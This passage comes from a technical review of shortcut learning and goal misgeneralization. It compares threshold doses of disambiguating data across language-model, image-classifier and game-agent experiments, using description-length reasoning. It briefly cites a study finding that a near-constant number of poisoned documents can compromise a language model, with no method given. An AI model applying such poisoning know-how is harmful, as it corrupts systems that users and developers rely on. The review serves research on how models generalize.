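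- When the watermark banks are larger, the network switches to the watermark later, because it has more patterns to learn. One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the text and the formula agree.

The prediction is not trivial, although the method could be criticized as circular because both sides of the comparison come from training the same kind of network on the same kind of images. The lengths come from runs in which only one cue is informative, while the observed switches come from runs in which the cues compete.

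### When more data leads away from the intended cue

In the second version of the task, the network relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, it switched from shape to the watermark, and its accuracy fell on images where only the digit predicted the label.

We can explain this by putting different round numbers into the formula. Suppose the shape rule takes 3,600 bits to state and, with 15 percent of labels flipped, the labels take another 0.6 bits per image. The watermark rule takes 15,600 bits to state, and the labels then take no extra bits. Color alone doesn't help here, so the other option is to send the labels without a rule.

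| Training images | No rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | **5,000** | 6,600 | 15,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | **9,600** | 15,600 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | **12,600** | 15,600 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | **15,600** | **15,600** |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 21,600 | **15,600** |

The shape rule takes the fewest bits only between 9,000 and 20,000 images. If the watermark rule took just 6,000 bits, the shape rule would never take the fewest. The network would switch directly from memorizing to using the watermark at 6,000 images, and it would not use shape at any dataset size.

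Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can keep a classifier on the intended cue, because it needs more data to learn a complex proxy. This would be difficult to apply in practice, since the useful range of dataset sizes depends on the lengths of both rules, and someone who doesn't know about the proxy can't measure its length. The second switch also looks like progress on ordinary test images, where accuracy can rise from 85 to 100 percent.

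The upper limit also applies only to some datasets. In the second version, the digit and the watermark disagree only on the images with flipped labels, where the label always follows the watermark. These images are the opposite of disambiguating examples because they are evidence against the intended cue, and a larger dataset contains more of them. In the experiments with sentences and number sequences, the label followed the intended cue whenever the cues disagreed, so no proxy can predict better than the intended cue and the formula gives no second switch.

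Correcting labels would therefore be an alternative to limiting the number of images. Reducing the share of flipped labels from 15 to 5 percent would cut the shape rule's loss by about half, and the second switch would then take roughly twice as many images.

*When More is Less* describes a loosely similar problem with medical images. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second hospital and tested on both. They divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and used the lowest of the four accuracies as the score. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered this score in 43 percent of the 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses they tried.

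Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and a disease is often more common at one hospital than the other. Combining the data therefore made the hospital a proxy for the disease. In 37 of the 47 combinations that got worse, accuracy rose for the patients whom the proxy classifies correctly and fell for the rest.

The extra images came from a new source and created a proxy that a single hospital's data could not contain, so this isn't the switch that the formula predicts. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the dataset constant, 51 percent of the combinations got worse, compared with 43 percent when the dataset grew, so having more images helped somewhat.

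The differences among diseases fit the formula better. Adding data from another hospital almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often hurt their detection of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest this is because pneumonia is harder to recognize, so the network relies more on which hospital the image came from.

### Evidence that builds up more slowly

Marty and colleagues predict that doubling the gap in rule length will double the number of images needed for the switch. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) finds a steeper relation in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

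In one of their tasks, a transformer saw sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns and had to predict the next ball. The network could memorize those urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could estimate the contents of any urn from the balls drawn so far. The second strategy is simpler and works for new urns, but memorizing predicts the training sequences better. When the number of urns was intermediate, the network started near the general strategy and moved to memorizing as training continued. This resembles the second switch, because a rule that fits the training data better replaces one that generalizes.

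Their formula for the switch is

N = [complexity gap / (γ × loss gap)]^(1/(1 − α))

The constants γ and α depend on the network and the task, and a third constant, β, is an exponent on each strategy's complexity. When α is 0, the switch point is proportional to the complexity gap, as in the image experiments. When α is 0.5, doubling the gap would quadruple the switch point. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, this is because evidence for the better strategy accumulates more slowly as training goes on.

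Their model matched the transformers' predictions very closely in three tasks, but they first had to fit the three constants to the networks' behavior. They measured complexity without training a network, however, by writing each strategy as a program and running ordinary file compressors on its code and data.

The two results don't have to conflict, because N means different things. Wurgaft and colleagues use it to count steps within a training run, while for the image classifiers it is the dataset size, and each classifier trained until it stopped improving. A network that is still learning may not have used all the evidence in its data, so the simple formula might hold for dataset size but not for training time. Results from an experiment that stops after a fixed number of epochs could fall between the two.

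Wurgaft and colleagues also found that widening the network weakened the penalty on complexity, so wider networks switched to memorizing more readily. A switch point measured in a network with 256 units per layer therefore doesn't apply to a wider one.

### Cues that compete during learning

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a strong proxy can interfere with learning the harder cue. The formula leaves this out because it measures each rule separately, as though learning shape took as much data with color present as without it.

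The inputs are strings of values that are each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a relation known as XOR, so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the proxy, and it agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. That share shrinks as the strings get longer. In this setting, the network follows the proxy almost without exception, even after training on about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR with no proxy present.

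This happens because training changes a network most in response to examples it gets wrong or is unsure about. Once the proxy gives confident, correct answers for nearly all the examples, those examples hardly change the network, and its weights for the XOR cue almost stop growing.

The theorem is consistent with the formula, which also predicts a long delay when the proxy is nearly always right, but the formula could still get the length of the delay wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the length for a simplified model with a single unit and a fixed share of disagreements. If that share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the harder cue takes between four and five times as long to overtake the proxy in their model. The compression formula gives about six times. The two results are reasonably close given how different the derivations are, but a single unit is much simpler than a real classifier.

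When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated small networks with a fixed and sufficiently large share of disagreements, the networks eventually learned XOR but also kept the proxy, with different units responding to each cue.

Marty and colleagues observed a similar overlap. Their calculation compares rules that each use a single cue, so it predicts a sudden change from one rule to the other. But the trained classifiers changed gradually and probably relied partly on each cue around the switch, so the switch point is better read as the middle of a transition. Ordinary datasets, where many cues each predict part of the label, may have no single dominant cue to switch from.

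The benchmark is small partly because every point on a learning curve requires training a new network. Marty and colleagues have published their code, including scripts that run both versions of the task, but nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. The formula has therefore passed its test only with digits and one simple kind of network trained from scratch.

They expect a pretrained network to first switch cue at a smaller dataset size, because it has already learned some of the structure that the intended rule requires. This prediction is untested with this method, but it would fit the results of Warstadt and colleagues, whose models needed fewer disambiguating sentences after more pretraining.

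The design also differs from that of the dose experiments. Because color was not fully reliable, some of the images were disambiguating, 25 percent in the first version of the task. Marty and colleagues increased the size of the dataset and let the number of these images grow with it. They did not hold the size fixed and look for the smallest share that makes the network switch from color to shape.

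## The doses on a common scale

Marty and colleagues fixed the share of contradicting images and varied the size of the dataset. Nearly all the other experimenters did the reverse, so they report thresholds as percentages. Their training sets range from 1,000 questions to about three million game levels, so 1% is 10 examples in the smallest set and about 30,000 in the largest.

The table gives each threshold as both a share and a count. An asterisk marks a value calculated from the published figures. A range such as "0.3–1%" runs from the last dose that failed to the first that succeeded. The number sequences and English sentences come from Lovering and colleagues, MSGS from Warstadt and colleagues, CoinRun from Langosco and colleagues, and the three gridworld games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Min and colleagues added the swapped pairs to MNLI. The GPT-2 result is from Cruz and colleagues,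 and the Qwen result is from *Spurious Tool Use*.

| Experiment | Intended cue against proxy | Training set | Doses tried | Criterion | Threshold as share | Threshold as count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | Contains a 1, against contains a 2 | 200,000 | 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | No errors on any kind of test sequence | At most 0.1% | At most 200* |
| Number sequences | First number equals last, against contains a 2 | 200,000 | The same | The same | Not reached even at large doses | Not reached |
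| English sentences, four pretrained models | Three grammatical rules, against various proxies | 2,000 | The same | F-score above 0.99 | From 0 to at most 50%, depending on the pair | From 0 to at most 1,000* |
| MSGS, 100 million words of pretraining | Grammatical, against surface features | 10,000 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1% | Grammatical scores begin to predominate | 0.3–1% | 30–100* |
| MSGS, 1 billion words | The same | 10,000 | The same | The same | 0.1–0.3% | 10–30* |
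| MNLI with added swaps | Meaning, against word overlap | 392,702 | 0, 0.03*, 0.10*, 0.31%* | All swapped test pairs right | 0.03–0.10%* | 101–405 |
| GPT-2 trained by reward | "Film" or "movie", against starts with "A" | 24,576 | 0, 1, 5, 20, 50% | "High reward" on proxy-only prompts | At most 1% | At most 246* |
| GPT-2 trained by reward | High rating, against "review" | 24,576 | The same | The same | 1–5% | 246–1,229* |
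| Qwen2.5-7B with tools | Type of question, against a formatting instruction | 1,000 | 0 to 50% in steps of 10* | No effect of the instruction beyond noise | 20–30%* | 200–300* |
| CoinRun | Coin, against right-hand end | 100,000 levels | 0, 2, 3, 6, 11% | None stated; "greatly improved" | At most 2% | At most 2,000* |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese, against dish | 1.6 million levels* | 0, 0.001 to 10%, 100% | Judged from reward curves | About 1% | About 16,000* |
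| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese, against corner | 1.6 million levels* | The same | The same | About 10% | About 156,000* |
| Keys and Chests | Chests, against keys | 3.1 million levels* | The same | The same | About 10% | About 312,000* |

The English row covers a wide range because BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 each met the criterion on all 20 pairs, some with no disambiguating sentences. The Maze experiment has no row because it varied where the cheese could be rather than how often it moved. The counts include only the added pairs, not the counterexamples already in MNLI.

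### What an exception costs

A dose of 0.1 percent was two examples in the English tests, ten in MSGS and 200 in the number sequences. To compare such doses, we need to know how large an increase in the number of disambiguating examples makes up for a given drop in their share of the training data. None of these papers calculates this, but we can calculate it for an idealized learner from the two-part code that Marty and colleagues use.

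Suppose k of N training examples contradict the proxy. A learner that keeps the proxy does best to trust it with probability 1 − k/N. It then pays −log₂(1 − k/N) bits for each example that fits and −log₂(k/N) bits for each exception. The total is

N·H(k/N), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy. The total is very nearly the number of bits needed to say which k of the N examples are the exceptions, so the learner in effect keeps the proxy and lists the cases where it fails. If the intended rule predicts every label, the learner should switch once this list takes more bits than the extra length of the intended rule.

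Suppose the intended rule is 808 bits longer than the proxy, which is the number of bits needed to list 100 exceptions among 10,000 examples. The next table shows the threshold for the same gap in training sets of other sizes.

| Training examples | Threshold as count | Threshold as share | Bits per exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 161 | 8% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 68 | 0.07% | 11.9 |
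| 1,562,500 | 49 | 0.003% | 16.4 |

As the training set grows from 2,000 to 100,000 examples, the share of disambiguating examples needed falls more than a hundredfold, while the count falls by little more than half. The count falls because each exception takes more bits to pick out from a larger set. When k exceptions are rare among N examples, each one takes about log₂(N/k) + 1.44 bits. With a smaller gap of 114 bits, the counts for the first three rows are about 13, 10 and 8.

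If the share stays the same instead, the cost grows in proportion to the training set.

| Training set | Size | 1% as a count | Cost of listing 1%, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences | 2,000 | 20 | 162 |
| MSGS | 10,000 | 100 | 808 |
| GPT-2 prompts | 24,576 | 246 | 1,986 |
| CoinRun levels | 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,079 |
| Number sequences | 200,000 | 2,000 | 16,159 |
| Cheese-game levels | 1,562,500 | 15,625 | 126,239 |

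For this learner, 1 percent of the cheese-game levels is almost 800 times as much evidence against the proxy as 1 percent of the English sentences.

Measured code lengths give some idea of how large the gap between a rule and its proxy can be in practice. With BERT, the code for subject agreement was 150 bits long, and the code for the competing list of opening words was 12 bits long. Listing about 20 exceptions would take up the 138-bit difference, so the ideal threshold is near 1 percent of the 2,000 sentences. In the number sequences, the code for the rule that the first number equals the last was about 397,000 bits longer than the proxy's. No exception list in that series would have taken more than about 138,000 bits, so the ideal learner would never switch to the rule, and the actual network didn't adopt it either.

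The penalty for exceptions may be different in real networks, which can store some exceptions easily or stop training before they have fitted them all. The calculation also treats the gap between the rules as fixed. In the theory of Elliott and colleagues, the penalty for that gap grows as episodes accumulate, so the required count rises slowly as the share falls. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's single-unit model, a tenfold smaller share cuts the count by half or slightly more. The count rises in one model and falls in the other, but in both it changes far less than the share does.

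### Evidence for count over share

Experiments with competing cues offer some support for this. When Marty and colleagues enlarged their dataset while keeping a quarter of the images in conflict with the color rule, the classifier switched from color to shape. That share stayed constant, so it can't have determined the outcome by itself. But the number of ambiguous images grew too, and a quarter is far larger than most doses in the language experiments.

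Cheese on a Dish is closer to the usual case. The longer run at 0.1 percent, in which the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing, had roughly as many distinguishing levels as the shorter run at 1 percent. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from three seeds and one game.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of malicious documents needed to compromise a language model stayed nearly constant across very different dataset sizes. Their experiments involve no competing cue, so the results don't show how many examples it takes to displace one.

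Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues seems to suggest that the share of distinguishing levels matters more than their count, because it compares that share with how far below the maximum average reward training may stop. If that tolerance is fixed, adding levels at the same share makes no difference. But longer training usually brings the average reward closer to its maximum. If the tolerance shrank in inverse proportion to the number of levels, so would the share at the threshold, and the count would stay constant. The share should therefore matter more when training stops at a set standard of performance, and the count when training continues until the network handles the exceptions.

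A direct test would fix the number of disambiguating sentences at 100 and vary the number of ambiguous ones. In the supervised experiments in the table, the total number of examples hardly changes within a series, so the share and count of disambiguating examples rise together.

### Conflict on one side or both

Doses of the same size also aren't equivalent if they contain different kinds of disambiguating examples. Warstadt and colleagues used both proxy-only and intended-only examples. Lovering and colleagues and Cruz and colleagues used just the proxy-only kind, so in their data the proxy is present whenever the two cues conflict.

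If a share p of the training set has only the proxy and the rest is half "both cues" and half "neither", the proxy is present in (1 + p)/2 of the training set. The proxy-only examples are the ones where it misleads, so they make up 2p/(1 + p) of the examples with the proxy. If the share p is instead split evenly between examples with only the proxy and examples with only the other cue, the proxy misleads in p of the examples that have it.

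| Dose | One-sided: proxy-positive examples in conflict | Two-sided: proxy-positive examples in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 50% |

At small doses, a one-sided design gives about twice as much evidence as a two-sided design that the proxy's presence is unreliable, but no evidence that its absence is unreliable. At a dose of 50 percent, the right answer in a one-sided design is "no" for two thirds of the examples with the proxy and for all of those without it, so always answering "no" is correct more often than following the proxy.

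A one-sided dose also takes slightly fewer bits to list, because its exceptions all fall among the proxy-positive examples. Listing 100 exceptions in a training set of 10,000 takes about 709 bits instead of 808. About 118 one-sided exceptions would take 808 bits.

The larger problem is that the rule "say yes when both cues are present" fits every one-sided dose perfectly. At a one-sided threshold, the network may therefore have added a condition to the proxy without abandoning it. The two-sided doses in MSGS rule this out. So do most distinguishing levels in the cheese games, because a level with the cheese away from the corner shows the mouse both an empty corner and cheese somewhere else.

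MNLI's existing counterexamples are one-sided too. About 10.8 percent of the pairs with complete word overlap are not entailments, which corresponds to a dose of 5.7 percent in Lovering and colleagues' design. Listing those 261 exceptions among the 2,419 overlapping pairs would take about 1,200 bits, more than for the 1 percent dose in MSGS, yet BERT relied on overlap. This may be because the intended cue is much harder. Warstadt and colleagues point out that inference draws on syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world, and they expect such a cue to need more data than the ones they tested. It may also be because a network can use negation to fit many of the exceptions without giving up the overlap rule.

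### Repeats, wasted levels and stakes

A count of examples doesn't include how often each one is repeated in training. Warstadt and colleagues trained for five epochs in batches of 16, so ten disambiguating sentences appeared 50 times in total over about 3,125 updates. At 1 percent, 100 sentences appeared 500 times in total. Cruz and colleagues' 1 percent dose was 246 prompts, which appeared about 510 times in total over roughly two passes, so the two doses are almost equal by this measure.

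The CoinRun agent also replayed a fixed set of levels, so 2,000 randomized levels amounted to at least 4,000 games. In the gridworlds, ordinary training drew new levels for every batch, so a mouse that memorized how to handle one distinguishing level would gain nothing from it later. A text classifier can memorize an exception and get it right on every later pass. Repetition gives a network more practice with each example, but it also makes it easier to keep the proxy by memorizing the exceptions.

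Some levels counted as disambiguating provide no evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a level with unreachable cheese weakens the training signal, as if the share were lower. Excluding such levels removes about 7 percent of the disambiguating levels in Cheese in the Corner and reduces a 10 percent dose to 9.3 percent. The correction is much larger in CoinRun, where the results of Armstrong and colleagues imply that at most about 0.8 percent of levels penalize the proxy at a 2 percent dose. The difference between the two games is therefore probably larger than the fivefold difference in their published shares, although some mice in Cheese in the Corner must also have found the cheese by accident.

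The penalty for following the proxy also differs between tasks. In a text classifier, each example that contradicts the proxy means one whole wrong label. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses the full 10 points, while a mouse that collects too many keys often loses only a little reward through delay. Multiplying the share of contradicting examples by the average reward lost on each puts games on a common scale, but there is no obvious way to convert lost reward into the bits of a wrong label.

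The studies also use different criteria. Lovering and colleagues require an F-score of 0.99, and a network that gets half of the proxy-only English sentences wrong and everything else right scores only 0.80. In MSGS, a network that is right on half of each kind of disagreeing sentence scores 0, the midpoint between the two cues, and the reported transitions are where scores begin to favor the grammatical cue. The MSGS thresholds would be higher, perhaps much higher, under Lovering and colleagues' criterion.

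The CoinRun literature has a similar wording problem. Langosco and colleagues describe goal generalization at 2 percent as "greatly improved", while Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the same result as showing that 2 percent "prevents" goal misgeneralization. If "greatly improved" is the more accurate description, the threshold could be above 2 percent.

### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons within one experiment are the safest, because the training set stays the same size, so the share and the count of disambiguating examples must agree on which dose is larger. Cheese in the Corner needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels as Cheese on a Dish, with the same amount of training and the same criterion. GPT-2 needed more disambiguating prompts for the rating pair than for the "film" pair. In MSGS, models with more pretraining switched at lower doses, but the ranges are too broad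 to show how much lower.

When comparing doses across experiments, it is useful to check at least whether they rank in the same order by share and by count, because they often don't. One English pair has a threshold of 5 percent, or 100 sentences, while a dose of 0.1 percent in the number sequences is 200 sequences. The English threshold is fifty times as high by share but half as high by count.

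MSGS and Cheese in the Corner pass this test. The MSGS models pretrained on 100 million words switched at no more than 1 percent, or 100 sentences, while the mouse in Cheese in the Corner needed about 10 percent, or 156,000 levels. Even counting all five passes through the sentences, the difference is roughly 300 times. The 7 percent of levels that were unsolvable can't explain a difference that large, and a stricter criterion for MSGS would have to raise its threshold by about the same factor to close the gap.

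The cause of the difference is unknown. The text models had already learned from 100 million words, while the mouse started untrained, learned from reward instead of labels, and had to learn to navigate. The comparison is therefore between two whole training setups, and it doesn't show that goals in games are harder to learn than grammatical rules, or that reinforcement learning always needs more examples.

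CoinRun's dose is also lower than Cheese in the Corner's by both measures, at no more than 2 percent and 2,000 levels. This comparison is weaker because the CoinRun agents replayed their levels and "greatly improved" may be an easier standard to meet.

### Whether 1 percent is special

Several thresholds are close to 1 percent: the upper end of the range for two groups of MSGS models, the "film" pair, Cheese on a Dish, and the turning point in Jha and colleagues' number sequences. The CoinRun result is also close, at 2 percent. These similarities do not establish that networks generally need about 1 percent disambiguating data.

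The choice of doses can produce much of this pattern. One percent was the highest dose in MSGS but the lowest nonzero dose for GPT-2 trained by reward, and the lowest nonzero dose in the CoinRun series was 2 percent. In the GPT-2 and CoinRun experiments, a network that needed only 0.02 percent would have had the same measured threshold as one that needed nearly the full 1 or 2 percent.

Even a series with more steps is biased toward 1 percent. If the true thresholds in Lovering and colleagues' series were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 50 percent, about 37 percent of them would fall between 0.1 and 1 percent and be recorded as 1 percent. Only 11 percent would be recorded as 10 percent, because the step from 5 to 10 percent is much narrower on that scale.

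The thresholds also differ widely where the series of doses can show it. For GPT-2 trained by reward, they ranged from zero for three pairs to above 50 percent for counting spaces. A true threshold of 1 percent would mean 20 English sentences, 100 MSGS sentences or about 16,000 cheese-game levels. If every network followed the same rule, based only on the share of disambiguating examples, those counts would have to be equivalent. The classifiers that switched from color to shape at a constant 25 percent are evidence against such a rule.

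## Whether the dose measures the complexity of a cue

An engineer who knows the threshold dose knows how much disambiguating data to add. If the dose also measured the complexity of the intended cue, researchers could use it to work out which rules and goals are hard for a network to learn. The evidence so far suggests only that the dose reflects how much harder the intended cue is to learn than the proxy, for a particular kind of network trained in a particular way. Complexity contributes to that difference, but so do the visibility of each cue, the network's pretraining and chance.

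### The case for the dose

The main argument that the dose measures a cue's complexity is that threshold doses rank pairs of cues in much the same order as code lengths do. Lovering and colleagues found this with labels, though only weakly for GPT-2 in the final version of their paper, and Cruz and colleagues found it with rewards. For image classifiers, code lengths also predicted the approximate dataset size at which the network switched cues, with a correlation of 0.976.

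Measuring a dose also requires little access to the network. The experimenter has to train it and see its answers, but doesn't need its weights or internal activations. Measuring code length by training the whole network requires little more access, because the experimenter needs only the probability that the network gives each label. But game agents have no labels to encode, and researchers have measured doses but no code lengths for their goals.

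The drawback is the number of training runs. Seven doses with three seeds each, as in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, take 21 runs for one pair of cues, so the 190 pairs formed by 20 cues would take 3,990. Measuring code lengths takes only one series of runs for each of the 20 cues.

### A difference between two cues

A threshold dose depends on two cues, so it can measure at most the difference in their complexity. A threshold of zero shows only that the network prefers the intended cue, not by how much. For example, GPT-2 needed no disambiguating prompts for a pair with a code-length ratio of 1.33 or for one with a ratio of 5.64. Swapping the roles of the cues would help measure the preference, since the network would then have to adopt the harder cue.

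Differences are enough to rank cues if they are all measured from the same reference point. In the number-sequence experiments, that reference point is the proxy, which is always the presence of a 2.

A stricter check is whether the differences add up. Suppose A is the most complex of three cues and C the simplest. If doses measure gaps in complexity, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The table shows what this means for the idealized learner from the last section, assuming 10,000 training examples. That learner gives up the proxy when listing the proxy's exceptions takes more bits than the extra length of the intended rule.

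| Intended cue | Proxy | Gap, bits | Threshold, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | 300 | 31 |
| A | B | 500 | 56 |
| A | C | 800 | 99 |

The thresholds don't add up the way the bits do, since 31 and 56 sum to 87 rather than 99. Nobody appears to have trained networks on such a chain of cues. An experiment would need closely spaced doses and many seeds to distinguish 87 from 99.

### The same cues for different networks

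The threshold for a fixed set of cues falls as pretraining grows, so it can't be a property of the cues alone. In MSGS, models pretrained on 100 million words switched at a gap of between 295 and 808 bits, converted in the same way, and models pretrained on a billion words switched at a gap of between 114 and 295 bits. So the extra text reduced the typical gap by between almost nothing and about 700 bits.

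Description length has the same limitation in practice. Ideally it would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a rule, but even that differs between programming languages by up to a constant. Code lengths measured with networks vary because, as Marty and colleagues point out, a learning algorithm can already contain knowledge about the task.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes an extreme case in which every even digit in the training images has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. In the test images, the patch is in a random place. An ordinary fully connected network learns to rely on the patch's location, a rule that has a short code for that network, and does badly on the test images. A Deep Sets network can't learn this rule because its design ignores location, so the patch does no harm.

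More advanced pretraining doesn't make every feature easier to learn. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021), an early version of Immer and colleagues' paper, reports that fastText, an older and simpler set of word representations, gives a better inductive bias than BERT for some tasks.

A cue has no single complexity score, but a cue and a learner together could still have one. A threshold measured on BERT would then apply to BERT and give only weak evidence about a network with a different design or more pretraining.

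### Learning speed on both sides

A harder problem is that code length is itself based on learning speed. Marty and colleagues write that "a simple model is one that can be learned quickly". A cue has a long code when the network needs many examples to learn it, and a high threshold when the network needs many disambiguating examples to adopt it. The two measures could agree mainly because both depend on how quickly the network learns the cue.

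But the code length measures how a network learns one cue without competition, while the dose depends on how two cues compete. A network that can learn a cue in isolation may still not use it when another is available. The smallest MSGS models could detect irregular verbs but followed title case instead, and LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a strong proxy can almost stop a network from learning a harder cue. Marty and colleagues measured each rule separately and used the results to calculate where the classifier would switch, so competition between the rules could easily have made their calculation wrong.

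This defense is weaker for Lovering and colleagues' English sentences, where the code length for the intended cue comes from nearly the same task as the final test. Their second measure, the area under a loss curve, doesn't remove the problem because it too depends on learning speed.

The agreement therefore shows that learning speed in isolation predicts the dose, but not that complexity determines learning speed. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about game agents, illustrates the difference. Its two contributors guess that an agent adopts the goal encoded by the fewest parameters. Such a goal leaves the other parameters free, so more settings of the network are compatible with it and training is more likely to reach one of them. By this reasoning, a CoinRun agent learns "go to the end" because it takes fewer neurons than "pick up the coin and go to the end".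 A commenter replied that the order of learning may matter more, in which case an agent could adopt a fairly complex goal because it happened to learn it first. Neither the contributors nor the commenter had tested their guess.

### More visible cues with the same rule

Doubling the size of an object in an image doesn't change the complexity of the rule "answer yes if the object is red", but a network may rely on the rule more. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating a cue's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

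Each example in their main experiments begins with two numbers, one for the intended cue and one for the proxy. The sign of the intended cue predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time, and the sign of the proxy is right equally often or less. Each number is multiplied by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the network receives only the sum of the two resulting vectors. Multiplying the proxy by a larger factor makes it more available, but the rule for using it is still to check the sign of one number.

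Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples and tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. Because the cues are correlated and neither is perfect, even an ideal classifier uses both to some extent. The researchers therefore measured *shortcut bias*, the network's reliance on the proxy minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it.

When both cues were right 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the proxy even when it was right less often. In one setting, the proxy was 64 times as strong as the intended cue and right 85 percent of the time. We calculate from the design that the cues disagree in about 15 percent of the 3,200 training examples. Only the intended cue is right in about 320 of them, and only the proxy is right in about 160, but the network still relied on the proxy more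 than it should have.

The bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers, and it was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. They also derived an approximate rule for a very wide network with one nonlinear layer. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

amplification × μ

where μ is the distance of the cue's average from zero, in standard deviations. It is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 60 percent of the time. The less reliable cue would therefore dominate once its amplification was about five times as large. For linear networks, they proved that amplification produces no such bias.

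The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues made pictures of a circle and a square, in which the color of each shape predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the circle as they enlarged it. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the classifier was biased toward the circle even if it was the less reliable cue. In another experiment, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background made the classifier rely more on the bird.

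These results rule out reading the dose as the complexity of the written rule. They are less of a problem for reading it as practical description length, because a network probably learns a more visible cue faster, which would shorten its code. Hermann and colleagues didn't measure code lengths, but *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives this some support. It measures availability in realistic datasets by how closely a cue matches the patterns that a very wide network learns fastest.

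Hermann and colleagues also passed a cue's signal through one or more layers of random nonlinear units, which a network has to undo. This makes the cue harder to recover without making it fainter. Such *nesting* is closer to what people usually mean by complexity. When both cues had the same amplification, networks relied more on the one with less nesting.

Greater visibility and lower complexity therefore have the same effect on the dose, so the dose alone can't separate them. Title case may be the strongest proxy in MSGS because it visibly changes nearly every word in a sentence, rather than because its rule is simple. An experimenter could vary amplification and nesting independently and measure the doses to find how much amplification makes up for one layer of nesting.

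### Different results from different seeds

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, which suggested that color was an easier cue than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this test. The agent sees a reduced version of the image, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time.

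They built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, pure colors and objects that were always visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million games.

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred it and others still preferred the gem. Most agents could find their way through the maze as well as before.

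This is mainly because of how the agent receives colors. The image has separate red, green and blue grids. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that has learned to use the green grid will tend to follow a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. In another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line.

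Some of the variation remains unexplained. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background split about evenly between preferring a yellow line and preferring a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected these agents to behave alike, because the red line appeared in only one grid. In a batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

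If the same cues and the same training can produce opposite preferences, a single run can't measure complexity. But the agents in this study trained without disambiguating levels. Every goal had both the right color and the right shape, so the reward didn't favor either cue. Chance should also decide between cues of equal complexity, and "bright in the red grid" and "bright in the green grid" are about as equal as two cues can be. If complexity matters, the random seed should matter less when one cue is much simpler than the other. Nobody has tested this with the maze agents.

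Seeds also affect the definition of a threshold. Suppose one network in ten still follows the proxy at a certain dose. An experimenter who trains three networks with different random seeds would see all three follow the intended cue 73 percent of the time, and would then record the dose as sufficient. The experimenter would need 29 seeds for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The definition of a threshold should therefore include the share of networks that must follow the intended cue.

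Code lengths also vary between seeds. In one of the toxicity experiments by Cruz and colleagues, the intended cue's code length averaged 137 bits over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 24. The ratio of the proxy's code length to the intended cue's was 2.06, with a standard deviation of 0.42. This variation may explain some of the disagreement between doses and code lengths.

### Different results from different training methods

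Choosing training levels by regret greatly reduced the share of distinguishing levels that the gridworld mouse needed, although the cues stayed the same. Counting only the levels the mouse trained on removes part of this effect. Researchers could also compare cues only under one standard training method, as engineers test the hardness of metals with a fixed load.

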